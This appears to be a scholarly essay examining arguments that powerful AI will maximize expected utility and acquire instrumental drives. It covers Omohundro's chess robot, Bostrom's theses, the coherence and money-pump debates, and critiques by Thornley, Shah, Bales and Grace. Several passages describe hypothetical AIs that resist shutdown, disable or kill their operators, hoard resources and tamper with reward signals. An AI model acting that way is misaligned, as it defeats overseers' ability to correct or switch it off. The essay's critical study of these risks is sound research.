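Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in March 2008, at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Memphis. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he began by saying that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those that speakers had discussed at the conference, would converge on a particular architecture through learning and self-improvement. He then argued for a weaker claim, that a self-improving system will have an incentive to remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and that the limit of this process is to behave as a rational economic agent. A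 few sentences later he said, "Let's now proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational", and went on to describe what AIs will want, mostly without repeating the condition about resources.

A falling ball approaches its steady speed without quite reaching it, but we can calculate how far it has to fall before the difference is too small to matter. Omohundro offered no similar calculation of how close a machine comes to perfect rationality, and calling rationality a limit does not supply one. In Musgrave's terms, "Let's now proceed on the assumption" sounds like a heuristic assumption, but the forecast requires a negligibility assumption, namely that any irrationality left in a powerful AI will be too slight to change what it does about its off switch.

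Omohundro also moved from the theorems' agents, which behave as if they had a utility function, to machines that actually contain one and protect it. He didn't derive this from the theorems. He argued instead that a system may start with goals buried in a complicated algorithm, but if it expects future versions of itself to make further changes, it should write its present goals down clearly so that those versions will serve them. This is plausible for a system that already has stable goals and cares what becomes of them, but it cannot show that a system without stable goals would acquire them.

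Omohundro had only ten minutes in Memphis and referred listeners to his paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), for the details. Its abstract is more guarded than the talk in places. It says that self-improving systems "strive for their actions to approximate" rational behaviour, and that drives are tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. But it still claims that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and that almost all systems will protect their utility functions. Omohundro allowed exceptions for some unusual systems, such as one whose utility depends on what is stored in its own memory.

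### The chess robot

Omohundro's main example was a machine that plays chess. In the September 2007 talk, its utility function is the total number of games it wins in the future. A machine that no longer runs wins no games, so it tries to protect itself, although its programmer never considered the possibility. It also seeks matter and energy, which are most plentiful in space. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," he said. By March 2008, the chess robot in his example also broke into other computers to copy itself.

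In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot now kills the roboticist, because it expects further attempts to unplug it and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors, and it resists being made to play checkers as well because it would then play less chess. Omohundro compared it to a paranoid sociopath and recommended building machines with cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement.

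The behaviour depends heavily on what the utility function counts. Suppose a robot's utility is the total number of games it wins, and it wins nine out of ten. It can expect 9 wins if its owner unplugs it after ten games, and 900 if it prevents this and plays a thousand. A second robot assigns a utility of 1 to winning the current game and 0 to not winning it. It has a reason to stay plugged in until that game ends, but not afterwards. Both robots satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but only the first has a lasting motive to disable its owner, because its goal extends indefinitely into the future.

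Ordinary chess programs differ from both robots because they only score positions on a board and search through possible chess moves, which do not include pulling out a plug. Omohundro knew that a robot's behaviour depends on what its goal refers to. In Memphis he described a robot with an internal register that records its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can give up chess and increase the number directly. If its goal is to win actual games, it cannot take this shortcut. The chess robot example therefore assumes that the designers successfully tied the goal to events in the world but forgot to include anything else that matters.

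Some readers thought Omohundro was describing present-day software. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research blog, summarized his paper as a claim about "AIs of the kind we already have". Omohundro had invited this reading by including the systems presented at the conference in his claim, though he was predicting what they would become after improving themselves.

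Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the example to the thought that a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to avoid being turned off, since it would then play no chess. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily. The inference needs no economic axioms. It requires a machine that pursues a goal over time, understands what its off switch does, can act to avoid being turned off, and has no stronger reason to leave the switch alone. The longer argument used expected-utility theory to support the claim that nearly every powerful AI would be such a machine. Someone can therefore reject that claim and still accept the warning about the robot.

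### Designers, computing power and the same utility function

Omohundro's *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) adds an argument that does not depend on machines rewriting themselves. It considers the control system of Iron Dome, an Israeli missile defence that uses two $50,000 missiles for each interception. A crude rocket that will land in an empty field is not worth $100,000 to shoot down, but one heading for a town is. The controller has to weigh expected harm against expected cost, and lives depend on its doing so consistently. Omohundro inferred that designers of important systems will be strongly motivated to make them maximize expected utility.

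This argument is easier to check than the one about self-improvement, because we can ask engineers what they build. But it supports a narrower conclusion. A missile controller can calculate expected utilities over a list of incoming rockets without having any preference about whether it is running next year. We can extend the argument from the controller to the chess robot only if we assume that designers will also give their machines goals about the future of the world.

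Omohundro also considered machines that lack the computing power to be fully rational. The computation needed to find the best action grows exponentially with the number of steps, so real machines have to approximate. He defined "rationally shaped" systems as those that make the best approximation their computing power allows. As their computing power grows, they progress from simple reflexes through learning and deliberation to full rationality. He reported that sufficiently powerful rationally shaped systems still have all the troublesome drives, and that weaker ones are driven to gain resources until they can act on those drives.

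This is a real step towards de-idealization, and it answers the objection that no computer can maximize expected utility exactly. However, it replaces only one of the false assumptions. A rationally shaped system has limited computing power, but it still has a fixed utility function, which it maximizes as well as it can. If powerful AI systems turned out to have shifting goals, or goals that apply only within a task, this result would not predict how they behave.

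### Hanson and Yudkowsky on human-like agents

The economist Robin Hanson also applied economic models to AI, but drew much less alarming conclusions. In late 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. On 8 December Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only more numerous and cheaper to make. Yudkowsky's own argument was about what happens when someone starts changing the designs of the minds inside the boxes.

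Hanson (2008) replied the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that critics of economics usually make the opposite complaint. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people are identical, selfish, immortal and all-knowing, and that every deal is perfectly enforced. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. All usable models leave out almost everything, so what matters in each case is which omissions and false assumptions "would most mislead us".

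Hanson suggested that a model of AIs might need to account for their ability to copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds, and reveal their inner workings to show that they mean to keep a promise. He also defended the assumption of selfishness. Yudkowsky had written that an economy of truly selfish people would collapse or need vastly more policing. Hanson thought it would survive with somewhat more policing.

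One reader was unconvinced, and asked for extremely strong arguments before relying on inherited property rights to protect people from self-modifying machines. As the comment implies, the forecast depends much more on whether institutions can restrain the machines than on whether the machines are selfish. We could predict that a thousand equally powerful AIs under laws they cannot break would trade for what they want, and that a single AI no police force can restrain would take it, even if all of them had the same utility function. Expected-utility maximization produces the alarming forecast only with added assumptions about power and the institutions around the machine.

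Hanson's test is close to Solow's idea of a crucial assumption and is fair to both sides, but it is hard to apply to machines that nobody has observed. Hanson continued to trust the economic approach. His *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) called economics "rather robust", because most of its theory already concerns abstract agents who always make the best possible move. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) was more cautious. It described relabelling the people in existing models as AIs as tempting, but declined to do so because there was too little evidence about how AI systems behave. Yudkowsky's approach drew a related criticism from Richard Ngo, who also works on AI risk. In a later published chat with Yudkowsky, Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's early writings on self-improvement had focused too much on "a very powerful abstraction" and too little on how messy such abstractions become in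 practice.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes a different case for concern, based on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom qualified this claim with the phrases "more or less" and "in principle". The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

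Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, not full rationality as a philosopher might define it. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but Bostrom took no stand on that, because the man might still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom also allowed for minds so alien that they contain nothing we would call a belief or a desire. The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it does not require an idealized agent, but it also does not give the probability that an AI will have a dangerous goal. Bostrom warned in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that any particular goal is easy to build into an AI.

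The instrumental convergence thesis does support predictions. Bostrom discussed five intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. He argued that an agent with a goal for the future can often do more to achieve it if it is still around, and concluded that agents would care about survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. An agent might still choose to change its final goals, for example to convince trading partners that it will keep its promises, or because storing part of its utility function takes more resources than that part is worth.

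Bostrom disagreed with part of the reasoning Omohundro relied on. Omohundro had mentioned Dutch books, sets of bets that each look acceptable to an agent but together guarantee a loss. An agent is vulnerable to them if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Bostrom accepted this but denied that it gives agents any strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. So he did not expect every intelligent agent to become perfectly coherent, and he reached most of Omohundro's conclusions without that step. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but said his own treatment differed substantially.

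Bostrom's conclusion therefore survives without the utility theorem, but it still depends on the assumption that the agent has final goals and plans ahead to achieve them. In Musgrave's terms, this is again a domain assumption. The thesis is hard to dispute for agents that satisfy it, but leaves open whether future AI systems will.

Bostrom hedged unevenly, even within the paper. Just before the formal statement about "many intelligent agents", he wrote that some instrumental goals are likely to be pursued by "almost any intelligent agent". He attached the most conditions to his most dramatic prediction, that a machine would seek unlimited resources. It concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with cheap technology for settling space. Bostrom said that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar power, might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources.

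The expected-utility maximizer does return in a few places, including a footnote about an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. An expected-utility maximizer given this task could keep checking that it had counted correctly. Say the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100 and each check reduces it tenfold. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. The gains never reach zero, so if checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it will go on checking and acquire more resources to do so. If each check reduced utility by as little as 0.001, where success is worth 1, the AI would stop after one. An agent content with 99 percent certainty would not check at all. The example therefore depends on both maximization and the assumption that checking has no downside, which Bostrom stated.

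### An architecture that did not yet exist

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the new name of Yudkowsky's organization), were unusually clear about which machines they meant. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), they argued that people cannot yet specify what they value precisely enough to hand it to a very powerful machine. They compared the machine to a genie that carries out any moral theory to the letter throughout the universe. If we tell it to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single experience. If we tell it to minimize human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone.

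Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a future architecture with a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs in the world. In a footnote, they distinguished it from "today's reinforcement learning agents". Such an agent has no goal except to maximize expected reward. It may take control of its own reward signal, and it may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. In another footnote, they called a well-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence only a preliminary step, partly because it treats the agent as separate from its environment and ignores the physical limits of the agent's computing and the resources it uses.

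These footnotes plainly state an assumption about which systems the argument covers. For those systems the genie comparison is instructive, since a machine that literally maximizes a formula will exploit whatever the formula leaves out. But if engineers build powerful systems in some other way, the argument needs another premise to apply to them. This matters in practice because reinforcement learning, which one of the footnotes set aside, is now a standard part of training the leading AI systems. Muehlhauser and Helm did not derive their warning about human values for these systems, though it may still apply to them.

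### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much larger audience. He repeated both theses and kept most of the qualifications. The orthogonality thesis still includes "more or less" and "in principle". In the instrumental convergence thesis, "many intelligent agents" became "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", which is slightly stronger but still doesn't cover all agents. He also kept the passage denying that Dutch books give agents a general reason to become coherent.

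In the next chapter, Bostrom used the theses to consider whether disaster is the default outcome. He added a third premise, that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and inferred that this superintelligence may shape the future of life that began on Earth, "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals", and would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit. The words "may", "could easily" and "probably" still mark this as an argument about risk. But "could easily" goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which established only that such goals are possible. Bostrom supported it by claiming that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is easier to program than human values are. That is a claim about how engineers build AI systems, and it fits a machine whose goals are written in code better than one that acquires them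 in training.

Bostrom used the paperclip machine, now running a factory, to answer the suggestion that a limited goal would be safe. If the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, a sensible Bayesian agent (one that updates its probabilities as evidence comes in) will never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it can keep using resources to reduce the remaining doubt. Bostrom also considered an agent that settles for a good enough chance of success, and replied that it might still choose an extravagant plan, since nothing in its goal rules one out. This reply doesn't depend on maximization, but it is weaker because it shows only that the agent has no reason to avoid taking over more of the world, whereas a maximizer has a reason to do it. To predict what the agent that settles would do, we would have to know how it comes up with its plans.

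## The argument that capable systems must maximize expected utility

Omohundro expected machines to remove their inconsistencies, while Bostrom thought that many inconsistencies would do a machine too little harm to matter. Yudkowsky developed Omohundro's view in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He asked why an AI system would care that expected utility is popular with academics, and answered that agents whose choices do not fit the theory end up with less of what they themselves want. Alignment researchers have used this argument, called the coherence argument, to predict that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

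### How inconsistent choices lose money

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to get pineapple instead. The diner then accepts two free swaps, first pineapple for onion and then onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice, minus a penny. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. Yudkowsky calls the diner's behaviour a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better. The penny can stand for time or any other resource.

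An agent that trades at inconsistent rates can also lose resources for nothing in return. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

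Yudkowsky used such rates of exchange to describe agents that choose as if they followed them. He imagined a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. The administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000. If no options fall in between, the administrator's choices fit a price of $510,000 per life just as well as $590,000.

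A similar argument applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and a 0.7 chance of landing tails. We offer it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts. It then loses a fifth of an apple however the coin lands, which makes the offer a simple Dutch book.

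The most elaborate example is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If we set the utility of getting nothing at 0, the first preference requires

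u($1 million) > 0.9 u($5 million)

and halving both sides gives 0.5 u($1 million) > 0.45 u($5 million), which is the opposite of the second preference. The pair violates the independence axiom, because the second choice is just the first choice with a 50 percent chance of getting nothing added to both options.

To turn these preferences into a loss, Yudkowsky introduced a switch with two settings, A for the certain million and B for the 90 percent chance of five million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, the agent prefers a 45 percent chance of five million to a 50 percent chance of one million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If it wins the toss, it faces the original choice, prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

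Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that these were "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than theorems. He thought the real proof was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he did not know how to demonstrate simply. He also acknowledged that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argued that if a powerful machine went in circles only where avoiding them was too hard to compute, people would not notice the circles either, so it might make sense for them to treat the machine as if it were coherent.

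Written out in steps, the argument for worrying about such machines is as follows.

1. Theorems show that agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent them as expected-utility maximizers.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. We will therefore be able to represent these systems as expected-utility maximizers.
4. Expected-utility maximizers pursue goals in the world, so they will tend to protect themselves and gather resources.

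Yudkowsky's essay argues for approximate versions of the first three steps. The last step comes from the wider literature on AI risk, and without it the argument gives no cause for alarm.

### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people had cited for the first step, including in many papers and posts about AI. He concluded that none of them proves that step.

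| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | The agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization |
| Savage's theorem | A similar set of axioms, with no probabilities given in advance | The same, with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | The agent will accept a sure loss if its beliefs break the laws of probability |
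| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | These degrees of belief work like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities |

The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems assume the axioms that the coherence argument is supposed to establish, and neither theorem involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve a sure loss, but like Cox's theorem, they constrain only beliefs. Someone whose beliefs meet those constraints could still have circular preferences and pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start.

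The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that capable systems must maximize expected utility. Suppose a shopkeeper has to order stock before knowing whether the summer will be wet. Umbrellas will earn 4 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, sunglasses will earn 0 in a wet summer and 4 in a dry one, and newspapers will earn 1 in either. Tossing a coin to choose between umbrellas and sunglasses earns 2 on average in both kinds of summer, so newspapers are a dominated choice. Newspapers also fail to maximize expected utility whatever the chance of rain, because the better of the other two always has an expected value of at least 2. The theorem establishes a general link between being dominated and failing to maximize expected utility whatever the probabilities.

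The theorem applies only if every result has been given a number. Suppose a shopkeeper cares about profit but also about not ruining a neighbour who sells umbrellas, and has no view on how to weigh one against the other. Then we could not assign the numbers, and the theorem would not apply.

Thornley also examined the 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. He found that Omohundro had shown at most that an agent without vulnerabilities has no circular preferences, and had then treated such an agent as though it ranked all its options. But an agent can have no circular preferences and still not rank all its options, because it may have no view about most pairs of them. Thornley also objected that Omohundro had ignored the continuity axiom.

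Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Thornley had overstated his case, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. For any two states of the world, let A(w₁, w₂) be the amount an agent would pay to move from the first to the second. A negative amount means the agent would have to be paid to move. If the amounts around a loop of states add up to more than zero, someone can lead the agent around the loop and keep the total. So an agent that nobody can exploit in this way cannot have circular preferences. For instance, if it would pay 2 to move from tea to coffee and 3 to move from coffee to juice, it must demand at least 5 to move from juice back to tea.

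Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, a much weaker result than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah himself had pointed out that the theorem also assumes completeness without stating it as an axiom, because A assigns an amount to every pair of states.

Shah also thought it unfair to call a plain-English summary of a theorem false because it omits a condition, since any such summary has to leave some out. This is reasonable when the missing condition is uncontroversial, but philosophers had disputed completeness long before anyone applied the theorem to machines. Shah agreed that writers should highlight conditions that limit how widely a theorem applies, though he would have highlighted a more basic one, that the AI system has preferences at all. By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about how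 serious a mistake others had made.

### An agent that cannot compare two options

Even without a theorem, a money pump might force agents to have complete preferences. Testing this requires distinguishing indifference between two options from having no view on how they compare.

Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollar bills will prefer either pile if we add a dollar to it. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where a person may prefer neither, even after we add a dollar to the egg. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and completeness rules out such gaps.

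Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg with a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It first chooses whether to keep A or move on to a second choice, between B and A⁻. Since it does not prefer A to B, it may move on. Since it does not prefer B to A⁻, it may then choose A⁻. It has lost a dollar, even though it knew from the start which choices it would face.

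This pump works only if the agent happens to choose A⁻ when it could equally well choose B. Thornley proposed preventing this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. By the second choice, the agent has turned down A, so the policy rules out A⁻, which is worse than A, and the agent takes B. It gives up nothing by doing so, because it never preferred A⁻ to B.

The same policy would require the pizza diner to act against a preference. After trading mushroom for pineapple and pineapple for onion, the diner would have to refuse to return to mushroom, despite preferring it to onion, because a mushroom slice minus a penny is worse than the mushroom slice the diner turned down at the start.

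Thornley argued that an agent with gaps never faces this conflict, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming, and it can predict what it will do later. Suppose the policy forbids B because B is worse than an option A that the agent turned down. The policy would go against the agent's preferences only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that had foreseen that both B and C were worse than A would have kept A.

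### Gustafsson's money pumps

The most thorough defence of money pumps is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson agreed that the simple pizza pump is unconvincing. If the diner knows all the offers in advance and the penny is due at the last swap, the diner can foresee that accepting onion will lead to paying for mushroom. The diner therefore takes pineapple, refuses onion, and pays nothing.

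Gustafsson therefore rearranged the offers. The exploiter first asks the diner for a penny to keep the mushroom slice and hear no more offers. If the diner refuses, the exploiter offers onion, and if the diner refuses that too, pineapple. The diner would take pineapple over mushroom at the last offer, and would take onion at the second because the diner prefers it to the pineapple that would follow. The first choice is then between onion and a mushroom slice minus a penny. The diner prefers the mushroom slice, so even a diner with foresight pays the penny, although refusing every offer would have kept the same slice for free.

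He built a similar trap for preferential gaps. The agent owns the egg and faces up to four choices:

- take the egg minus $1, or go on;
- take the egg minus $2, or go on;
- take the album, or go on;
- take the album minus $1, or keep the egg.

The agent has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. Gustafsson argued that it should be cautious and take what is on offer if going on could lead to something worse but not to anything better. At the last choice, the agent might pick either option. At the third, going on could lead to the album minus $1 but not to anything the agent prefers to the album, so it would take the album. The second choice is then between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again it might pick either. At the first, going on could lead to the egg minus $2 but not to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus $1. It therefore takes the egg minus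 $1 immediately, although it could have kept the whole egg by refusing every offer.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids this trap too. It can decline all four offers, because once it has turned down the album it will not accept the album minus $1. The two philosophers therefore disagree about the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, an offer that the agent has already turned down gives it no reason to refuse anything now.

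Separability is an attractive standard for rational people, who often do better to forget options they no longer have. A forecast that relies on it needs different support, because it assumes that advanced AI systems will ignore their own past choices. The mathematics does not rule out a system that keeps a record of the options it has turned down, whether engineers design it that way or training produces it.

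Gustafsson's arguments for two other axioms, transitivity and the version of independence that the standard theorem uses, also rely on completeness. Bales, who examined the whole coherence argument in 2023, was more optimistic about completeness than Thornley. He suspected that an exploitability argument for it succeeds if the aim is to model how an AI system behaves rather than to establish how it actually makes decisions. He left the question open because he thought the coherence argument already fails at continuity.

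Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid any smaller chance above zero. These payments seem extravagant, but each one buys a lower risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales could imagine a capable AI system like this, for example one that gives infinite weight to infinite suffering. He suggested that researchers could drop continuity and work with a less restrictive model, or keep it and state that it is a simplifying assumption.

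Philosophers are still arguing about independence as well. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can give it up without becoming exploitable. The switch example suggests how. If the agent decides before the coin toss to set the switch to B, and sticks to that afterwards, it pays one penny and gets the gamble it wanted. Like Thornley's policy, this lets a past decision constrain a present choice.

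In the same month, Adam Elga and Gustafsson published *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, which defends the standard theory against another common departure from it. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers known chances to unknown ones. For example, if an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Elga and Gustafsson argue that under very general conditions, agents that care about ambiguity in this way will make a sequence of choices in which they give something up for nothing in return.

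### Would anyone exploit the flaw?

Gustafsson wanted to establish what rationality requires. He held that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on luck, so it does not matter how likely anyone is to offer the trades. He also said that his argument does not aim to show that non-circular preferences are useful. But someone forecasting what AI systems will be like has to ask how likely the trades are to be offered and whether non-circular preferences are useful.

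Bales presents a case for expecting advanced systems to lack circular preferences and similar flaws. On this argument, people will work hard to make AI systems more capable, companies will keep the best systems and abandon the rest, and AI will increasingly help with the work. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, this effort should tend to remove them. Bales accepts that the tendency exists but doubts that it would remove every flaw, because some highly competitive institutions still have such flaws.

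One of Bales's examples is a company board with three members choosing among three plans. Alice ranks the plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has the same circular preferences as the pizza diner. Many boards decide by majority vote even though companies compete fiercely, so presumably either the cycles do them little harm or voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, which should make us hesitate to assume that more intelligence brings more consistency.

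To exploit a circular preference, an adversary has to know about it, want to take advantage of it, and be able to offer the right goods. If an AI system has inconsistent preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. An adversary who meets these conditions can probably also use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against a perfect expected-utility maximizer. Removing the inconsistency therefore gives the system less protection than it may seem to.

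Making a system's preferences consistent also has drawbacks. It takes time that could be spent improving the system in other ways, such as its understanding of financial markets. Full consistency may require impractical amounts of computation. And an AI system that helps to design its successor may have reason not to make the successor consistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that instead prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which is a change for the worse by the first system's preferences.

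Defenders of the coherence argument reply that it doesn't depend on anyone trying to exploit the agent. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small result to make this point in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Their agent moves between states over a number of steps, the result of each action is certain, and only the final state matters.

Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Staying in the first room is optimal only if that room is at least as good as the other two, and the same holds for the second and third rooms. The robot's behaviour is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case nothing it does matters. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a policy has this property exactly when its choices conflict in a way that links all the possible final states. They add that the result extends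 easily to nearly optimal policies.

The theorem avoids the complaint that money pumps are far-fetched, because it involves no trades or swindlers. The robot only misses chances to reach a room it prefers, if it prefers any. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof fails unless the agent always knows what state it is in. The theorem also doesn't compare the harm an inconsistency does with the burden of removing it, so Bales's point about that tradeoff still stands.

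Bales thinks the weaker claim is defensible that the effort put into AI systems will push them towards behaving like expected-utility maximizers, particularly in situations they often face and those where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Bostrom's position.

### A utility function for every behaviour

Suppose that an advanced AI system does turn out to be an expected-utility maximizer. In 2018 Shah argued that this alone tells us nothing about what it will do. Take any system, and let h be the entire history of the world up to some moment. Define a utility function by

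U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step by doing what it would have done anyway, and any other action would score less, so it maximizes this function.

Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Over ten steps it scores 10 out of 10. A robot with the goal of twitching as much as possible might guard its motors and power supply so that it could go on twitching. Shah's robot has no such goal. It behaves as though a random number generator were connected to its motors, and it keeps twitching even when someone is about to unplug it. No series of trades can exploit it, because it has no preferences in the ordinary sense.

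Even the behaviour in a money pump fits some utility function. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. The agent may prefer having a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it gets what it wants each time. Similarly, an airline has not tricked a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

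If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, we cannot infer that a system will seek power or resist being switched off just because it maximizes one. Step 4 of the argument therefore does not follow from step 3. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and he did not conclude that AI is safe. He objected only to the idea that a theorem about preferences proves people will build such systems.

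Wentworth and Lorell think this criticism usually comes from people who don't know what coherence means, though they exempt Shah. They grant that if an agent can receive rewards at every step, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, so their theorem counts only the final state, a restriction they call load-bearing. On their account, a coherence argument is about whether a system maximizes utility over a particular kind of thing, such as how the world will be later. It has force when the agent acts mostly to bring about distant results.

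The restriction makes the mathematics work, but it assumes something about the agent's goals before the argument starts. A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why we should think a superintelligence would belong to the restricted class. The same reader thought that people switch between the claim that a system can be represented as a maximizer, which is hard to dispute, and the claim that it is something like a maximizer on the inside, which needs its own argument.

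### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defended a link between coherence and goals without claiming to have proved it. Grace pointed out that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas a forecast is about what is likely. Coherence can therefore matter to a forecast without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more common than others.

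Grace also distinguished looking coherent from being coherent. She imagined two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other couple wants to go out, but one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

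Her example with a machine is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. Some utility function fits this sequence, since the program might like agreeing to things. But if the program has separate preferences for having a membership, for having a better one and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

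Grace described three ways this pressure could act. The system might reform itself, the people or processes that produce it might make it more consistent, or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones. She expected the reformed system to resemble the original with its conflicts removed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start wanting a particular sequence of twitches. Because it wastes less, it will pursue whatever it wants more effectively and so become more goal-directed.

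Grace did not claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure on them can't be overwhelming. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary page from Grace's organization, AI Impacts, adds that the pressure applies only to things whose choices could frustrate their own preferences, which would exclude Shah's twitching robot.

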